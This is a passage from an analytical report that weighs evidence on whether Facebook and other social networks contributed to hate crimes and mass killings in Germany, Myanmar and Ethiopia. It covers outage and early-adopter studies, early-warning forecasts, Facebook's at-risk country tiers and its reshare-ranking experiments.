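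Cowen also raised the sexual assaults in Cologne on New Year's Eve 2015, which could have caused a jump in both Facebook activity and attacks. That would explain why the two rose together nationally. It would explain why attacks rose more in high-use towns only if people there reacted more strongly to Cologne for some reason other than Facebook, such as their politics. The outages are the best evidence against this, because a server fault wouldn't have changed people's politics.

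The outage evidence also has problems. Cowen noted that internet outages by themselves didn't consistently reduce attacks, which "appears to exonerate Facebook". Müller and Schwarz read the same result as support for their argument, because they expect an effect only where many people use Facebook and when the page is full of posts about refugees. If outages had cut attacks in every week, they argue, the reason might have been that potential attackers were busy fixing their internet. This reply is reasonable, but it makes the conclusion depend on a combination of conditions that did not occur often. People with a broken home connection may also have been able to use Facebook on their phones, and an outage might only postpone an attack to the following week.

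Finally, Cowen argues that such an effect would show only that people use Facebook to organise attacks, as they might once have used the telephone, and not that Facebook makes them racist. Facebook would have contributed to the attacks either way, but the remedy would differ, because a company would look at groups and messages to disrupt organisers and at its own recommendations to limit persuasion. Müller and Schwarz themselves deny that social media cause attacks "out of thin air", and describe Facebook as a way for existing hatred to spread.

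### Early users in the United States and Russia

An outage is too short to show how years of social network use affect a place, so researchers have studied those effects using chance differences in where a network first caught on.

Twitter became popular after the South by Southwest festival in Texas in March 2007. Müller and Schwarz compared US counties that gained Twitter users because of the festival with counties that did not. The early users attracted others, and where those early users lived should have had little to do with local feelings about Muslims. During Trump's political rise, anti-Muslim hate crimes increased more in counties with more Twitter users.

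Akhtar, Hoang-Lee and colleagues (2025), in *A comment on "From Hashtag to Hate Crime"*, repeated the analysis and confirmed that a one-standard-deviation increase in Twitter use went with a 32% rise in hate crimes. This shows that the calculations are sound, but not that the festival was close enough to a random event to isolate Twitter's effect. The result became stronger when Akhtar and colleagues gave more weight to counties where Muslims were a larger share of the population, and weaker when they gave more weight to more populous counties. The effect was also stronger in urban areas, which is puzzling because the most populous counties are mostly urban. Higher levels of education reduced the effect.

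Russia's largest social network, VK, began among students in St Petersburg. Cities that sent more students to the founder's university while he studied there got more early users. Bursztyn, Egorov, Enikolopov and Petrova used this chance variation in *Social Media and Xenophobia*, which found that greater VK use increased ethnic hate crime only in cities that were already nationalist, and that the effect was larger for crimes with several perpetrators.

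A national survey experiment also provided evidence of persuasion. Social media led people to hold more xenophobic attitudes, especially if they were young, male or less educated, but it had no significant effect on the xenophobia they openly reported. Opinion polls that ask about xenophobia directly could therefore miss such a change and fail as an early warning.

### Where hostility already exists

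Other studies have also found that media have more effect where people are already hostile. According to Danning, Adena and colleagues found that Nazi radio led to more denunciations of Jews and more antisemitic letters to the newspaper Der Stürmer in places with a long history of antisemitism, but had the opposite effect where antisemitism had historically been low. Chan and colleagues found that broadband increased racial hate crime in the United States only in areas with more racism. In Indonesia, according to Weeraratne, campaigns against the Chinese minority led to riots only where local conditions gave the rhetoric some force.

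"Only where hostility already exists" could mean that a medium has no effect in tolerant places, or that it multiplies the risk by about the same amount everywhere but nobody can detect the increase where the risk is tiny. A 30% rise would add three attacks in a city that usually has ten. In a city that has one attack every ten years, it would add one every 33 years, too small an increase for a study to detect. The Nazi radio result fits neither reading, because the propaganda backfired in tolerant places.

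Both readings imply that a medium's effect should multiply the existing risk rather than add a fixed amount to it. Countries flagged by the Early Warning Project have about a 5% chance of a new mass killing over two years, and other countries about 0.6%. If an information system raised the risk by 30% everywhere (an invented figure), it would add 1.5 percentage points in a flagged country and less than 0.2 in the others. Fixing the system would therefore reduce the risk by roughly eight times as much in a flagged country. But nobody has shown that an effect on hate crime carries over to mass killing, so this only suggests looking at flagged countries first and doesn't estimate the effect.

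Besides existing hatred, education and the size of the targeted minority matter. In Rwanda, RTLM's effect on total violence was about half as strong where the share of Hutu household heads with some primary education was one standard deviation (six percentage points) higher. Yanagizawa-Drott thinks this is because literate people could check the station's claims against newspapers. The effect on civilian violence was also weaker where Tutsis made up more of the population, perhaps because attacking them seemed more dangerous. The effect on militia violence showed no such pattern, so a larger minority may deter civilians but not militias.

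### Evidence from poorer countries

Evidence is scarcer and less consistent for the countries ranked most at risk of mass violence than for Germany, the United States and Russia, which have strong states and few riots. Danning's review cites three studies that linked mobile phone coverage to more collective violence in Africa. In Iraq, however, better coverage was associated with fewer attacks on government and coalition troops, possibly because phones help informants as well as attackers. In Myanmar, *When Facebook Is the Internet* found no general link between access to Facebook and ethnic conflict, except possibly around the Rohingya crisis.

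The most relevant recent estimate for communal violence comes from the 2025 study of Indian hashtags by Schutte and colleagues, which found that the link between Hindu nationalist slogans and attacks disappeared during internet outages. The outages may not have been accidental, since PRIO's summary of the study describes them as government-imposed shutdowns. Schutte and colleagues excluded shutdowns meant to calm communal tension, but a shutdown with any official motive is still less random than a server fault. For instance, police might be out in force on the same day, which alone could prevent attacks.

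Adhya's 2026 working paper, *Conflict, Economic Activities and the Internet*, studies the aftermath of religious riots in India between 2019 and 2023. Riots reduced an area's night-time lights, a common stand-in for economic activity, by about 20% the following year. Faster mobile internet increased the loss by 1.2 to 5.1 percentage points. Adhya thinks that spiteful stories spread further on faster connections and discouraged people from trading with the other community. Places with fast internet may also have had more businesses that depended on being online, and so more to lose. The study doesn't show that faster internet makes riots more likely, because it measures the damage that follows them.

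### Access is not ranking

None of these studies isolates the effect of a recommender system. RTLM had no algorithm, and the studies of Twitter and VK measure how many people used the network. A Facebook outage removes the ranked feed along with private messages, groups, event pages and posts that people would have found themselves. If Facebook did cause a tenth of anti-refugee attacks in Germany, engagement ranking might have been responsible for nearly all of those attacks or for none. For example, if far-right users in a town mostly visited the AfD's page directly, a feed in date order would have given them much the same exposure.

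The results also do not transfer easily to mass killing. Only the Rwandan studies concern a genocide, and the station they examine belonged to the people organising the killing. The other studies count hate crimes, many of them vandalism, and are more relevant to riots.

The studies also predate generative systems that can produce fake footage of an attack within minutes. The effects could be larger now if rumours are faster and easier to produce, or smaller if people have learned to distrust video. To isolate the effect of ranking, researchers have to leave the network running and change only the order of the feed.

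## Myanmar, 2012 to 2017

Myanmar is the best-known case in which people blame a social network for mass killing. In 2017 its army killed thousands of Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, and drove about 700,000 others into Bangladesh. Nearly everyone online in Myanmar at the time used Facebook. The case is also a useful test of forecasting, because the Early Warning Project had ranked Myanmar among the three riskiest countries for three years in a row, and local activists had worried about hatred on Facebook since at least 2013.

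### The violence and the arrival of Facebook

Most Rohingya lived in Rakhine State, in the west. Myanmar's authorities call them Bengali immigrants, and decades of laws and policies have left most of them without citizenship. The army had carried out similar campaigns against them in 1978 and 1991–92.

In late May 2012, a Buddhist woman was murdered in Rakhine. According to Kissane's *Meta in Myanmar, Part I*, a newspaper blamed Muslims the next day and alleged rape, while photographs of the body spread online. UN investigators later doubted both the rape and the claims about the killers' ethnicity. On 3 June, a nationalist group handed out leaflets claiming that Muslims were assaulting Buddhist women. The same day, villagers pulled ten Muslim men off a bus and beat them to death. Violence spread through the state in June and again in October. It displaced more than 140,000 people, mostly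 Rohingya, and a government inquiry counted 192 deaths.

The fullest account of these years is the UN Human Rights Council's *Report of the independent international fact-finding mission on Myanmar* (2018), which draws on 875 interviews with victims and witnesses. The mission found that by the time violence broke out in 2012, a Rakhine political party, groups of monks and several officials had campaigned against the Rohingya for months, using printed publications, speeches, rallies and boycotts of Muslim shops. Security forces often stood by or joined in the violence. The mission rejects the government's description of it as a clash between two communities.

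Facebook can't have reached many people in Rakhine in 2012. A SIM card cost about $250 that year, and in 2010 only 0.25% of the population used the internet. Leaflets and rallies probably did far more to spread the campaign. But some of the few people online were powerful. Two days before the bus killings, the president's spokesman wrote on Facebook that "Rohingya terrorists" were crossing the border with weapons.

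By 2014 a SIM card cost $1.50. *Social Media Alone Isn't Making Us More Intolerant* (Samet, Arriola and Matanock, 2025) reports that more than a quarter of the population was online by 2016, and that roughly 95% of internet users were on Facebook. The Norwegian phone company Telenor didn't charge its customers for the data they used on Facebook. In 2015 a farmer told visiting researchers that he hadn't turned on his radio in years and got most of his news from Facebook.

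In October 2016 a small Rohingya armed group, later known as ARSA, attacked three border police posts and killed nine officers. The army responded with what it called clearance operations, and some 87,000 Rohingya fled to Bangladesh. On 25 August 2017 ARSA attacked a military base and up to 30 outposts, killing twelve members of the security forces. Within hours the army began attacking Rohingya villages. Soldiers, sometimes with local Rakhine men, shot villagers, raped women and girls on a massive scale and destroyed all or part of at least 392 villages, mostly by fire. Nearly 725,000 people fled within a year. Médecins Sans Frontières, a medical charity, estimated that the violence killed at least 6,700 Rohingya, and the UN mission considered an estimate of up to 10,000 deaths conservative.

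In early August 2017, before the ARSA attacks, the army began flying soldiers from two infantry divisions into Rakhine. The police recruited local Rakhine men through a fast-track scheme, and other Rakhine men received weapons. The UN fact-finding mission called the catastrophe that followed "foreseeable and planned".

### The forecasts before August 2017

The Early Warning Project ranked Myanmar first of 162 countries in *Which Countries Are Most Likely to Suffer Onsets of State-Led Mass Killing* (2015), as it had the year before. The project was already counting one mass killing in Myanmar, the army's decades-long campaign against ethnic minorities in the east, so the ranking concerned the risk of another. Advocates were warning of an imminent genocide of the Rohingya, and the project said that its models and volunteer forecasters supported their concerns.

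The Early Warning Project published its next list in April 2017, and it was still current in August. Myanmar ranked third, behind Sudan and Yemen, according to the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Early Warning Project Forecasts Countries at Highest Risk*. Sudan's estimate was 7%, so Myanmar's was at most 7%. The estimates used 2015 data and therefore did not reflect the army's operations in late 2016. Project staff did address that period in *Countries Most Likely to Experience State-Led Mass Killing* (2017), which warned that attacks on Rohingya communities might be the start of "a major escalation in lethal violence".

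The United States Holocaust Memorial Museum asked volunteers to estimate the chance that an armed group in Myanmar would systematically kill at least 1,000 civilians between April 2017 and March 2018. Its *Wisdom of the Crowds Tackles Atrocity Risk* (2017) gives the volunteers' estimates from just after the military's campaign against the Rohingya began.

| When | Who made the forecast | Myanmar |
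|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Statistical models | 1st |
| May 2015 | Statistical models | 1st of 162 |
| April 2017 | Statistical models | 3rd, at most about 7% |
| 31 August 2017 | Volunteers | 8% |
| 18 September 2017 | Volunteers | 55% |

These forecasts would have put Myanmar on a short list of countries to watch, but they did not show when the violence would start. Six days into the army's campaign, the volunteers still put the probability at 8%. Over the next 18 days they raised it to 55%, a roughly fourteenfold increase in the odds, but by then the killing was well under way. They were slow even to recognize violence that had already begun, though satellite images of burned villages and reports of 40,000 refugees soon gave them plenty of evidence.

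The volunteers might have acted earlier if they had been watching three developments that were visible without access to Facebook's data. In July, an ultranationalist monk, Wirathu, preached to crowds in northern Rakhine. Throughout August, Rakhine villagers and security forces blockaded a Rohingya village. The army also flew in two infantry divisions, which was probably the clearest sign, since armies seldom fly in that many soldiers without a reason.

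Whether a forecast is scored as correct also depends on the date assigned to the start of a mass killing. In Good Judgment Open's *Will there be a new episode of mass killing in Myanmar* (2016), 385 volunteers forecast whether a new episode would begin before 2017. Their estimate was 1% when the question closed on the last day of 2016, and the question was resolved as "no". The Early Warning Project's *State of the World* (2018) later dated the start of the Rohingya killing to 2016, because the project dates an episode from the first year in which more than 100 civilians die. The volunteers' forecast was reasonable on the evidence they had, but a researcher who scored it against the later record would mark it wrong.

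False alarms are easier to judge for this group of countries than for most because Good Judgment Open lists the outcomes for all 17 high-risk countries in the 2017–18 questions. Four resolved as "yes" (Iraq, Myanmar, the Philippines and South Sudan) and 13 as "no", a far better ratio than in the project's statistical test. However, the questions were easier because killing that had started before April 2017 could count towards a "yes".

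### Warnings about Facebook

People were expressing hatred of the Rohingya on Facebook before most of the country could use it. In 2011 people posted a large number of comments on the BBC's Burmese page because the broadcaster had described the Rohingya as an ethnic group in Myanmar, and some called for killing Muslims. Participants at a 2013 conference on internet freedom in Myanmar discussed the hateful talk about Rohingya that was starting to appear on Facebook. In 2014 Nay Phone Latt, a blogger who had co-founded a digital rights group after leaving prison, warned that the hatred people had absorbed could explode at any time. Kissane writes that by March 2018 Facebook had been receiving detailed warnings for six years.

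Facebook's ordinary system for reporting posts did not work well either. The Intercept's *Facebook Brushed Off the UN Five Separate Times Over Calls for Murder* (2018) describes how the UN mission used it to report a post that called a human rights defender a "national traitor" for allegedly helping the mission's investigation. Users had shared the post more than 1,000 times, and some comments called for the person's death.

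The Early Warning Project's ranking had no measure of online speech, so it would not have drawn anyone's attention to Facebook. *Myanmar most likely site of world's next mass killing*, an undated Coconuts article that appears to describe the 2014 list, gives Myanmar a 14% chance and quotes the project's reasons, which were authoritarian rule, an exclusionary ideology among the elite and state discrimination. If the 14% figure is from 2014, the project's estimate for Myanmar fell by at least half while millions of people were joining Facebook.

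Activists named Facebook in their warnings, and the warnings implied some obvious remedies, such as hiring enough moderators who could read Burmese and acting on death threats. But nobody was counting hateful posts consistently, so a forecaster could not have told whether the problem was worse in 2016 than in 2014. The warnings also gave no reason to single out the feed-ranking algorithm. Nay Phone Latt said that writers and monks were spreading the same hatred in public, which suggests that much of the campaign would have continued even if Facebook had been perfectly moderated.

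By 2015, the ranking and the warnings together gave the company good reason to spend more on moderation in Myanmar. Neither could have shown that removing calls for murder would prevent a massacre, but removing them is worth doing even if it doesn't.

### The case against Facebook

In March 2018, Marzuki Darusman, chair of the UN mission, made the most quoted judgement about social media's role in Myanmar. Time reported him as saying that social media had played a "determining role" and had substantially added to the acrimony and conflict there. He said that by social media he meant Facebook.

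The mission was more careful in its written report to the UN Human Rights Council six months later. It called Facebook "a useful instrument" for people spreading hate and described the company's response as slow and ineffective. It also said that how far posts had led to violence still needed independent examination. Facebook had been unable to give the mission data on hate speech in Myanmar. The mission's 875 interviews and its satellite images are strong evidence of what soldiers did in Rakhine, but much weaker evidence of what soldiers or civilians did because of Facebook.

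Facebook commissioned a review from BSR, a consultancy, and published it in November 2018. The company accepted BSR's conclusion that it had not done enough to prevent people from using the platform to incite offline violence. A company has little reason to admit this unless it is true. But BSR assessed Facebook's conduct against human rights standards and did not estimate how much violence the company's failures had caused.

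Amnesty International's *The Social Atrocity* (2022) argues that Facebook's algorithms, which were built to maximise engagement, actively pushed hatred of the Rohingya to more people. Amnesty relied partly on the UN mission and BSR, and partly on internal company documents. One of these, a 2016 study of Germany, found that Facebook's recommendations were helping extremist groups grow. The study makes Amnesty's account plausible, since the same company built both countries' feeds, but it can't show how many people in Myanmar saw a hateful post because of ranking, or what any of them did afterwards.

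The best evidence about who was behind the posts came in 2024. The Independent Investigative Mechanism for Myanmar, a UN body that prepares files for prosecutors, analysed 43 Facebook pages from July to December 2017 for *Anti-Rohingya Hate Speech on Facebook* (2024). It found clear evidence that the military had secretly run a network of pages to spread fear and hatred of the Rohingya, with the potential to reach millions, according to The Star's *Myanmar army behind Facebook pages spewing hate speech* (2024).

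Facebook removed many such pages in August 2018, a year after the campaign began. Within hours of the UN mission's first report, it took down 52 pages, 18 Facebook accounts and one Instagram account. The Jakarta Post (2018) put their combined following at almost 12 million. Dawn reported that the company also banned 20 people and organisations, including the army's commander-in-chief, Min Aung Hlaing.

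If the army was running the secret network's pages itself, the most direct remedy was to find and close them, which did not require changing the ranking algorithm. Ranking may have increased the pages' reach, but, as with the AfD's page in Germany, only Facebook could have measured by how much.

### A survey and a map of mobile coverage

In 2018, Samet and colleagues surveyed a representative sample of 4,280 people across all 14 of Myanmar's states and regions, asking whether it was acceptable to work with, live near or marry somebody of another ethnicity or religion. Intolerance was common, but it was highest among the people who were least online. If Facebook made people hate their neighbours, its users should be more intolerant than similar people who don't use it. Among those online, people who used Facebook more often were no more intolerant than those who used it less.

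Samet and colleagues suggest that Facebook users appeared more tolerant because they were younger, more urban and better educated. These differences are also the main weakness of the comparison with non-users. In an invented example, 40% of non-users would accept a neighbour of another religion, and 60% of users would have done so without Facebook. If Facebook had cut the users' figure to 50%, they would still look more tolerant than non-users. Comparing frequent with occasional users is a better test because both groups had joined Facebook, but they may differ in other ways.

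The survey has other limitations. It took place after the killing, so it can't show whether attitudes were different before Facebook arrived. It would miss any hatred that spread from Facebook to people who never used it. It also measures average attitudes among users, which would barely change if a small number became willing to join an attack. Some respondents may have given more tolerant answers than they believed, as the Russian survey experiment suggests people do.

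Still, the survey results are hard to reconcile with the popular account that Facebook turned a tolerant public into a hateful one. If the effect were that large, users should have been noticeably more intolerant than non-users, unless their youth and education completely masked the difference.

In *When Facebook Is the Internet*, the economist Tuuli Tähtinen used mobile coverage as a proxy for access to Facebook, because most people in Myanmar went online by phone, mainly through the Facebook app. She found that places with coverage generally did not have more ethnic conflict, or more intense conflict. The exception was the area of the Rohingya crisis, where she found suggestive evidence that coverage was associated with a slightly higher probability of conflict.

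This design avoids some of the survey's problems because it measures violence rather than opinions and includes people without Facebook accounts. But coverage is a rough measure of Facebook use, so the study could have missed a modest effect. Coverage also makes violence easier to report. A massacre in a village with no signal may never enter a database, which would make connected places look more violent by comparison. This bias could explain some or all of the slight effect in the Rohingya crisis. It also makes the general null result more convincing, since it would push the estimate upwards.

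The study can't detect an effect that was the same everywhere. If Facebook made the whole country more willing to accept an attack on the Rohingya, villages with and without coverage would have suffered equally.

### Soldiers, militias and officials

Neither study tests whether Facebook helped the people who organised and carried out the killing. A national survey of 4,280 people would include few soldiers, if any. The two divisions that committed some of the worst crimes came from outside Rakhine, so their exposure to Facebook did not depend on the signal in the villages they attacked. In Rwanda, by contrast, many of the killers lived within range of the radio station that researchers were studying.

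Facebook could have contributed to the violence in several ways. Soldiers may have read the army's propaganda there before they deployed, and Facebook may have made local men readier to accept the weapons that officials offered them. The generals certainly used the site to justify themselves. At the height of the operations, Min Aung Hlaing called the "Bengali problem" an "unfinished job" in a Facebook post. The UN mission found that the army had become more popular with the Buddhist majority, and this support may have made the campaign less risky for its leaders.

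All of this is plausible but hard to prove. State media, sermons and the army's own indoctrination carried similar messages. The campaigns of 1978 and 1991–92 show that the army could drive out the Rohingya without social media, although they don't show whether it would have acted on the same scale without it in 2017. Facebook probably made the propaganda cheaper and spread it further. It is unknown whether fewer people would have died without Facebook, and how much of any effect was due to its ranking of posts is even less certain.

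Researchers could learn more about Facebook's role in the violence by interviewing soldiers and local attackers about what they had seen and who had recruited them, as Straus did in Rwandan prisons. Facebook could also disclose who saw posts from the army's secret pages, and how many of those views came from recommendations rather than from people following the pages. The UN fact-finding mission asked platforms to indefinitely keep copies of everything they removed so that courts could use them.

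Courts have done little to settle whether Facebook contributed to the violence. In late 2021 Rohingya refugees sued the company in California for $150 billion, claiming it had failed to stem hate speech against them. US judges dismissed the case on legal grounds before trial, so they never weighed the evidence on causation.

Human Rights Myanmar monitored Facebook, Telegram and TikTok in the year to July 2026 and identified 612 hate speech posts that it considered serious enough to justify restriction under human rights law. It warned that weaker moderation could bring back the climate that preceded the atrocities. There is no comparable earlier count, as with Umati's figures for Kenya.

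The UN mission had recommended a more systematic approach, and Sri Lanka Brief's *OHCHR Myanmar report* reproduces its recommendations. The mission wanted every platform in Myanmar to set up an early-warning system for emergencies, with outside groups advising on it and checking how well it worked. It also wanted platforms to assess the human rights risks before entering any country with serious ethnic or religious tensions. Facebook was already operating in most such countries, so it had to decide which of them needed attention first.

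## Ethiopia and Facebook's list of at-risk countries

In 2019, the year after it admitted doing too little in Myanmar, Facebook began working on a list of "at-risk countries", where it thought posts on its network might help incite violence. It moved Ethiopia into the highest-risk category around the end of that year. War broke out in Tigray, in northern Ethiopia, roughly a year later, on 4 November 2020.

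Much of what outsiders know about the list comes from thousands of pages of internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former employee, gave to US regulators and Congress in 2021. Journalists saw redacted copies. The collection is incomplete, and some documents have no date. Many are posts on an internal message board where employees proposed changes or argued about them, so Facebook may never have carried out the plans they describe.

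### How Facebook sorted countries

Facebook had separate lists of countries for elections and for violence. Platformer's *The tier list* describes the election list, which managers presented at a meeting in late 2019.

| Election tier | Countries | What Facebook provided |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | Brazil, India, United States | "War rooms" that watched the network continuously, dashboards, alerts to local election officials |
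| One | Germany, Indonesia, Iran, Israel, Italy | Much the same, with less enforcement of the rules and fewer alerts outside the election period |
| Two | 22 others | No war rooms |
| Three | Everywhere else | Review of election posts only if a moderator passed them up |

Facebook put Ethiopia in its top tier for violence but in neither of its top two election tiers. Sissons and Isaac (2021), who were both directors at Facebook, write in *Our Approach to Maintaining a Safe Online Environment in Countries at Risk* that the company reviewed countries' risk of offline violence every six months. According to Platformer, the countries that the company gave the highest priority got classifiers (software that flags posts likely to break Facebook's rules), staff who tracked viral posts around the clock, and translations of the rules into their official languages.

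Facebook has kept its criteria secret, so outsiders cannot calculate the list's sensitivity or precision. Miranda Sissons told Platformer that the company also considered how severe the harm would be and whether it could design an effective remedy. Ethiopia was easy to identify as at risk. David Kaye, then the UN's special rapporteur on freedom of expression, visited in December 2019 and later said it was "on everybody's radar" that trouble on Facebook could spill over into the streets.

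According to one internal note, Facebook typically took a year to build hate speech classifiers and improve enforcement after making a country a priority. The team was also short of people because managers kept asking it to "firefight" in India, Bangladesh and Pakistan. The plan in the note was to build classifiers first for countries with ongoing violence and to rely on rapid-response tools where the violence was temporary. This was a sensible way to use scarce engineers, but it worked against early warning because the year of building would start only after violence had begun.

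### What Ethiopia lacked

In June 2020 a Facebook employee told colleagues about an audit of the company's defences in the most at-risk countries, Mackintosh reported in *Facebook knew it was being used to incite violence in Ethiopia* (CNN, October 2021). The audit found "significant gaps", especially in Myanmar and Ethiopia. Facebook had no classifier for hate speech or misinformation in Amharic or Oromo, two of Ethiopia's most widely spoken languages.

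In the same month, the murder of Hachalu Hundessa, a popular Oromo singer, set off a wave of mob violence. Berhan Taye, who worked for the digital rights group Access Now, recalled watching livestreams of lynchings on Facebook. In July, Access Now and other groups asked the company to stop its algorithms from boosting posts that incited violence and to make temporary changes to sharing. Sissons replied in October, a few weeks before the war began, that Ethiopia was in the company's "highest priority tier", according to Media Matters.

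Facebook estimated that building a classifier took a year. By that estimate, if it had started on one for Amharic when it moved Ethiopia into the top category, it would have finished at about the time the war began. Instead, Facebook listed Amharic and Oromo among the languages to prioritise in the first half of 2021. An Amharic classifier was working by that summer, about twenty months after the company identified the risk.

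The classifier did not ensure that Facebook removed harmful posts. In July 2021 a user claimed that Tigrayan civilians had helped rebel forces kill and rape people in the town of Raya Kobo, and called on people to win freedom "through struggle". The classifier flagged the post, and two Amharic-speaking moderators each judged that it broke the rules. Facebook then overruled them and restored it. The Oversight Board, which the company set up to review such decisions, later found that the post broke the rules on incitement.

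Facebook was also short of people who could read the posts. Amnesty International's *A Death Sentence for My Father* (2023) reports that Sama, a contractor in Nairobi, employed about 25 moderators for Ethiopia, who worked in three of the country's 85 languages. Meta's *An Update on Our Longstanding Work to Protect People in Ethiopia* (2021) says that less than 10% of the population used Facebook, but in a country of 117 million that could still mean as many as 470,000 users per moderator. One moderator told Amnesty that when his team reported a new term of abuse for Tigrayans, a reply could take months.

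User reports did little to fill the gap. Among at-risk countries, Ethiopia had the lowest share of users who completed a report after starting one. Facebook blamed low digital literacy, but the forms were confusing and often not in local languages.

Facebook employees knew about these problems in Ethiopia. In March 2021 a team reported that accounts linked to the Fano, an Amhara militia, were using Facebook to recruit, raise money and "seed calls for violence". The team recommended removing the network and warned, "Current mitigation strategies are not enough." Another internal document from 2021 rated Ethiopia's risk of violence as "dire" and scored the company's capacity to deal with violent and inciting posts there at zero out of three.

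Facebook told CNN that it had spent two years adding staff with local expertise and now covered Amharic, Oromo, Somali and Tigrinya. That can be true even though, by its own scoring, the company was still doing very little of what Ethiopia needed.

### Ranking changes that need no translation

Moderators and classifiers have to understand a post before acting on it. Facebook could also change its ranking to slow the spread of every post, whatever its language, which was especially useful in a country like Ethiopia. Facebook's internal post *Big Levers Ranking Experiment* describes three of these "content-agnostic" changes and says they can fill gaps in fact-checking and classifier coverage.

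Under one change, "reshare depth demotion", Facebook shows copies of a post to fewer people when they are at a depth of two or more in a chain of shares. If somebody posts a photo, a friend shares it, and a friend of that friend shares the copy, the last copy is at a depth of two. *The Diffusion and Reach of (Mis)Information on Facebook* (González-Bailón et al., 2024) describes sharing as a tree with the original post at its root. The tree is wide when many people share the post directly, and deep when the post passes from person to person.

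A modest cut in views can have a large effect because sharing compounds. In a hypothetical example, each copy of a rumour leads to 1.2 further copies on average, so the tenth round of sharing produces about six times as many copies as there were at the start. If the demotion cuts views by a third and shares fall in proportion, each copy leads to only 0.8 more, and the tenth round produces about a tenth as many copies as there were at the start.

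The "reshare speed limit" works in a similar way but slows posts that are moving quickly down a chain.

The remaining change Facebook proposed was to delete the predicted-reshare term from the score that orders posts in a feed. Since 2018 Facebook had ranked posts largely by "meaningful social interactions" (MSI), a weighted total of the comments, reshares and reactions it expected each post to get. In a version that probably dates from late 2020, a comment counted for 15 points, a love reaction for 2, a reshare for 1.5 and an angry reaction for nothing. The predicted-reshare term estimated how much activity would follow further down the chain if the viewer reshared the post.

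A simplified example shows what this would do. The weights are Facebook's and the other numbers are invented.

| | Family photo | Rumour of an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a comment × 15 | 10% → 1.5 | 6% → 0.9 |
| Chance of a love reaction × 2 | 20% → 0.4 | 0 |
| Chance of a reshare × 1.5 | 0 | 10% → 0.15 |
| Predicted activity after a reshare | 0.1 | 1.5 |
| Score | 2.0 | 2.55 |
| Score without the predicted-reshare term | 1.9 | 1.05 |

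Removing the term moves the photo above the rumour in the feed without anyone at Facebook reading either post. Facebook had already removed the term for posts about politics and health. It wanted to extend the change to all posts because the software that recognised political posts missed many of them in at-risk countries.

### What the internal tests measured

The plan was to test the three changes for a month in most of the top-tier at-risk countries outside the United States. One per cent of users would get each change, and another one per cent would keep the ordinary feed for comparison. The post predates the test, so it contains no results.

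A colleague asked in the comments whether there was evidence from outside the United States. A commenter replied that Facebook had already used reshare depth demotion in Ethiopia and Sri Lanka and that it had reduced inflammatory content, but gave no figure.

Amnesty describes an earlier experiment, from November 2019, that limited how deep reshares could go. The employee who ran it reported that several kinds of harmful content fell, including posts with calls to violence. The MSI total also fell, but other core measures of engagement did not change. The employee suggested keeping the limit as a "break the glass" measure for crises, with a weaker version in place before a crisis or even permanently. Social Media Today quotes figures from another internal study that help explain why such a limit might work.

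| Evidence | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reshare limit, November 2019 | Harmful content, engagement | Harmful content fell; MSI fell; other engagement measures did not |
| Depth demotion in Ethiopia and Sri Lanka, undated | Inflammatory content | Fell, by an unstated amount |
| Study of misinformation | Share of views that came after two reshares | 38% for links, 65% for photos |
| Three-way test, undated | Inflammatory content, misinformation, "essential content", engagement | Planned; no result in the post |

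For these results, Facebook measured what people saw, not whether they went on to commit violence. *Big Levers Ranking Experiment* describes the changes as the best at catching content that "could potentially lead to violence" in crises, but that refers to how well they catch a type of post. Concluding that they would reduce attacks requires assuming that some attacks would not have happened without those posts. Outside research on opinions gives some reason to doubt this, since *Reshares on social media amplify political news* found no detectable effect on beliefs when researchers removed reshared posts from American users' feeds.

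The planned test could not have detected an effect on violence anyway. If one user in a hundred has a safer feed, almost everyone in a mob in any given town will have the ordinary one. Facebook would have had to make the change in whole districts chosen at random and compare attacks there with attacks in the other districts. If the change prevented a tenth of attacks, the share that Müller and Schwarz attributed to Facebook in Germany, researchers would need about 1,500 attacks in the unchanged districts alone to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. All the incidents in the German study would barely have been enough, and counts of attacks in a war zone are much less reliable.

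The loss of engagement was easier to measure, and it mattered to management. In April 2020 an employee summarised Mark Zuckerberg's feedback on "soft actions", meaning steps short of removing a post. The employee wrote that "Mark doesn't think we should go broad" and that the company would not launch a change with "material trade-offs with MSI", Facebook's engagement metric. Amnesty takes this as evidence that Zuckerberg put engagement before safety. It does show that Facebook could reject a safety measure because it reduced engagement. But the same document names Ethiopia as a country where Facebook would try soft actions temporarily, so it is weak evidence that he blocked them there.

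### The killing of Meareg Amare

Meareg Amare was a Tigrayan professor of chemistry at Bahir Dar University, in the neighbouring Amhara region. On 9 October 2021 an anonymous Facebook page called "BDU Staff", with more than 50,000 followers, posted his picture and claimed he had carried out "abuses" and was hiding at the university. The next day the page named his neighbourhood and accused him of helping in massacres. Commenters called him a snake. Some asked why people were wasting time on Facebook instead of going to his house.

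His son, Abrham Meareg, reported the posts repeatedly from 14 October. Members of the company's "trusted partner" programme, which gives selected local groups a direct line to its staff, raised them through that channel and in two video calls. The company agreed only to monitor the posts. On 3 November, 25 days after the first post, a group of men followed Meareg home from work and shot him. They threatened to shoot anyone who gave him medical help, and he lay in the street for seven hours before he died. Facebook answered his son's reports on 11 November. According to Abrham Meareg, one of the posts stayed up until December 2022.

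Neighbours told Abrham Meareg that the killers kept referring to the Facebook post. This evidence is second-hand, but it is more direct than anything in the Myanmar case. The posts had accused Abrham's father, shown his photograph and given his approximate address. The killers might still have found him without Facebook. He was well known in the city, where he had lived for years, and Amhara militants were attacking Tigrayans elsewhere.

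Amnesty describes a similar case in the Oromia region. In December 2020 several Facebook pages accused Itsay Assefa, a Tigrayan businessman, of supporting an Oromo rebel group. About two years later armed men killed him and his son Dawit at home. His family says the killers repeated the accusations from the posts. Facebook's part is harder to judge here because the rumour had time to spread by other means. Threats also caused harm short of killing. The journalist Lucy Kassa fled to Nairobi in 2021, then had to flee again after an account with over 200,000 followers posted her photo and called for her arrest.

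The changes to reshares would probably have done little to protect Meareg Amare, because followers of "BDU Staff" could see the posts directly from the page, at a reshare depth of zero. According to internal figures that Social Media Today quotes, only about 20% of content from pages gets its views at a depth of two or more. Facebook may even have been using the depth limit at the time. Haugen had left the company before she testified to the US Senate in early October 2021, so the comment about using the limit in Ethiopia must be older than the posts about Meareg, though nobody has said how long the measure lasted.

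Facebook might have saved him by reading the reports and deleting two posts, and it did not need a better forecast to do that. The company had known for two years that Ethiopia was dangerous, the war was a year old, and local groups had pointed to the exact page. Each warning was more specific than the last, but the company's process for acting on them was too slow or too cautious.

### Amnesty's case and Meta's reply

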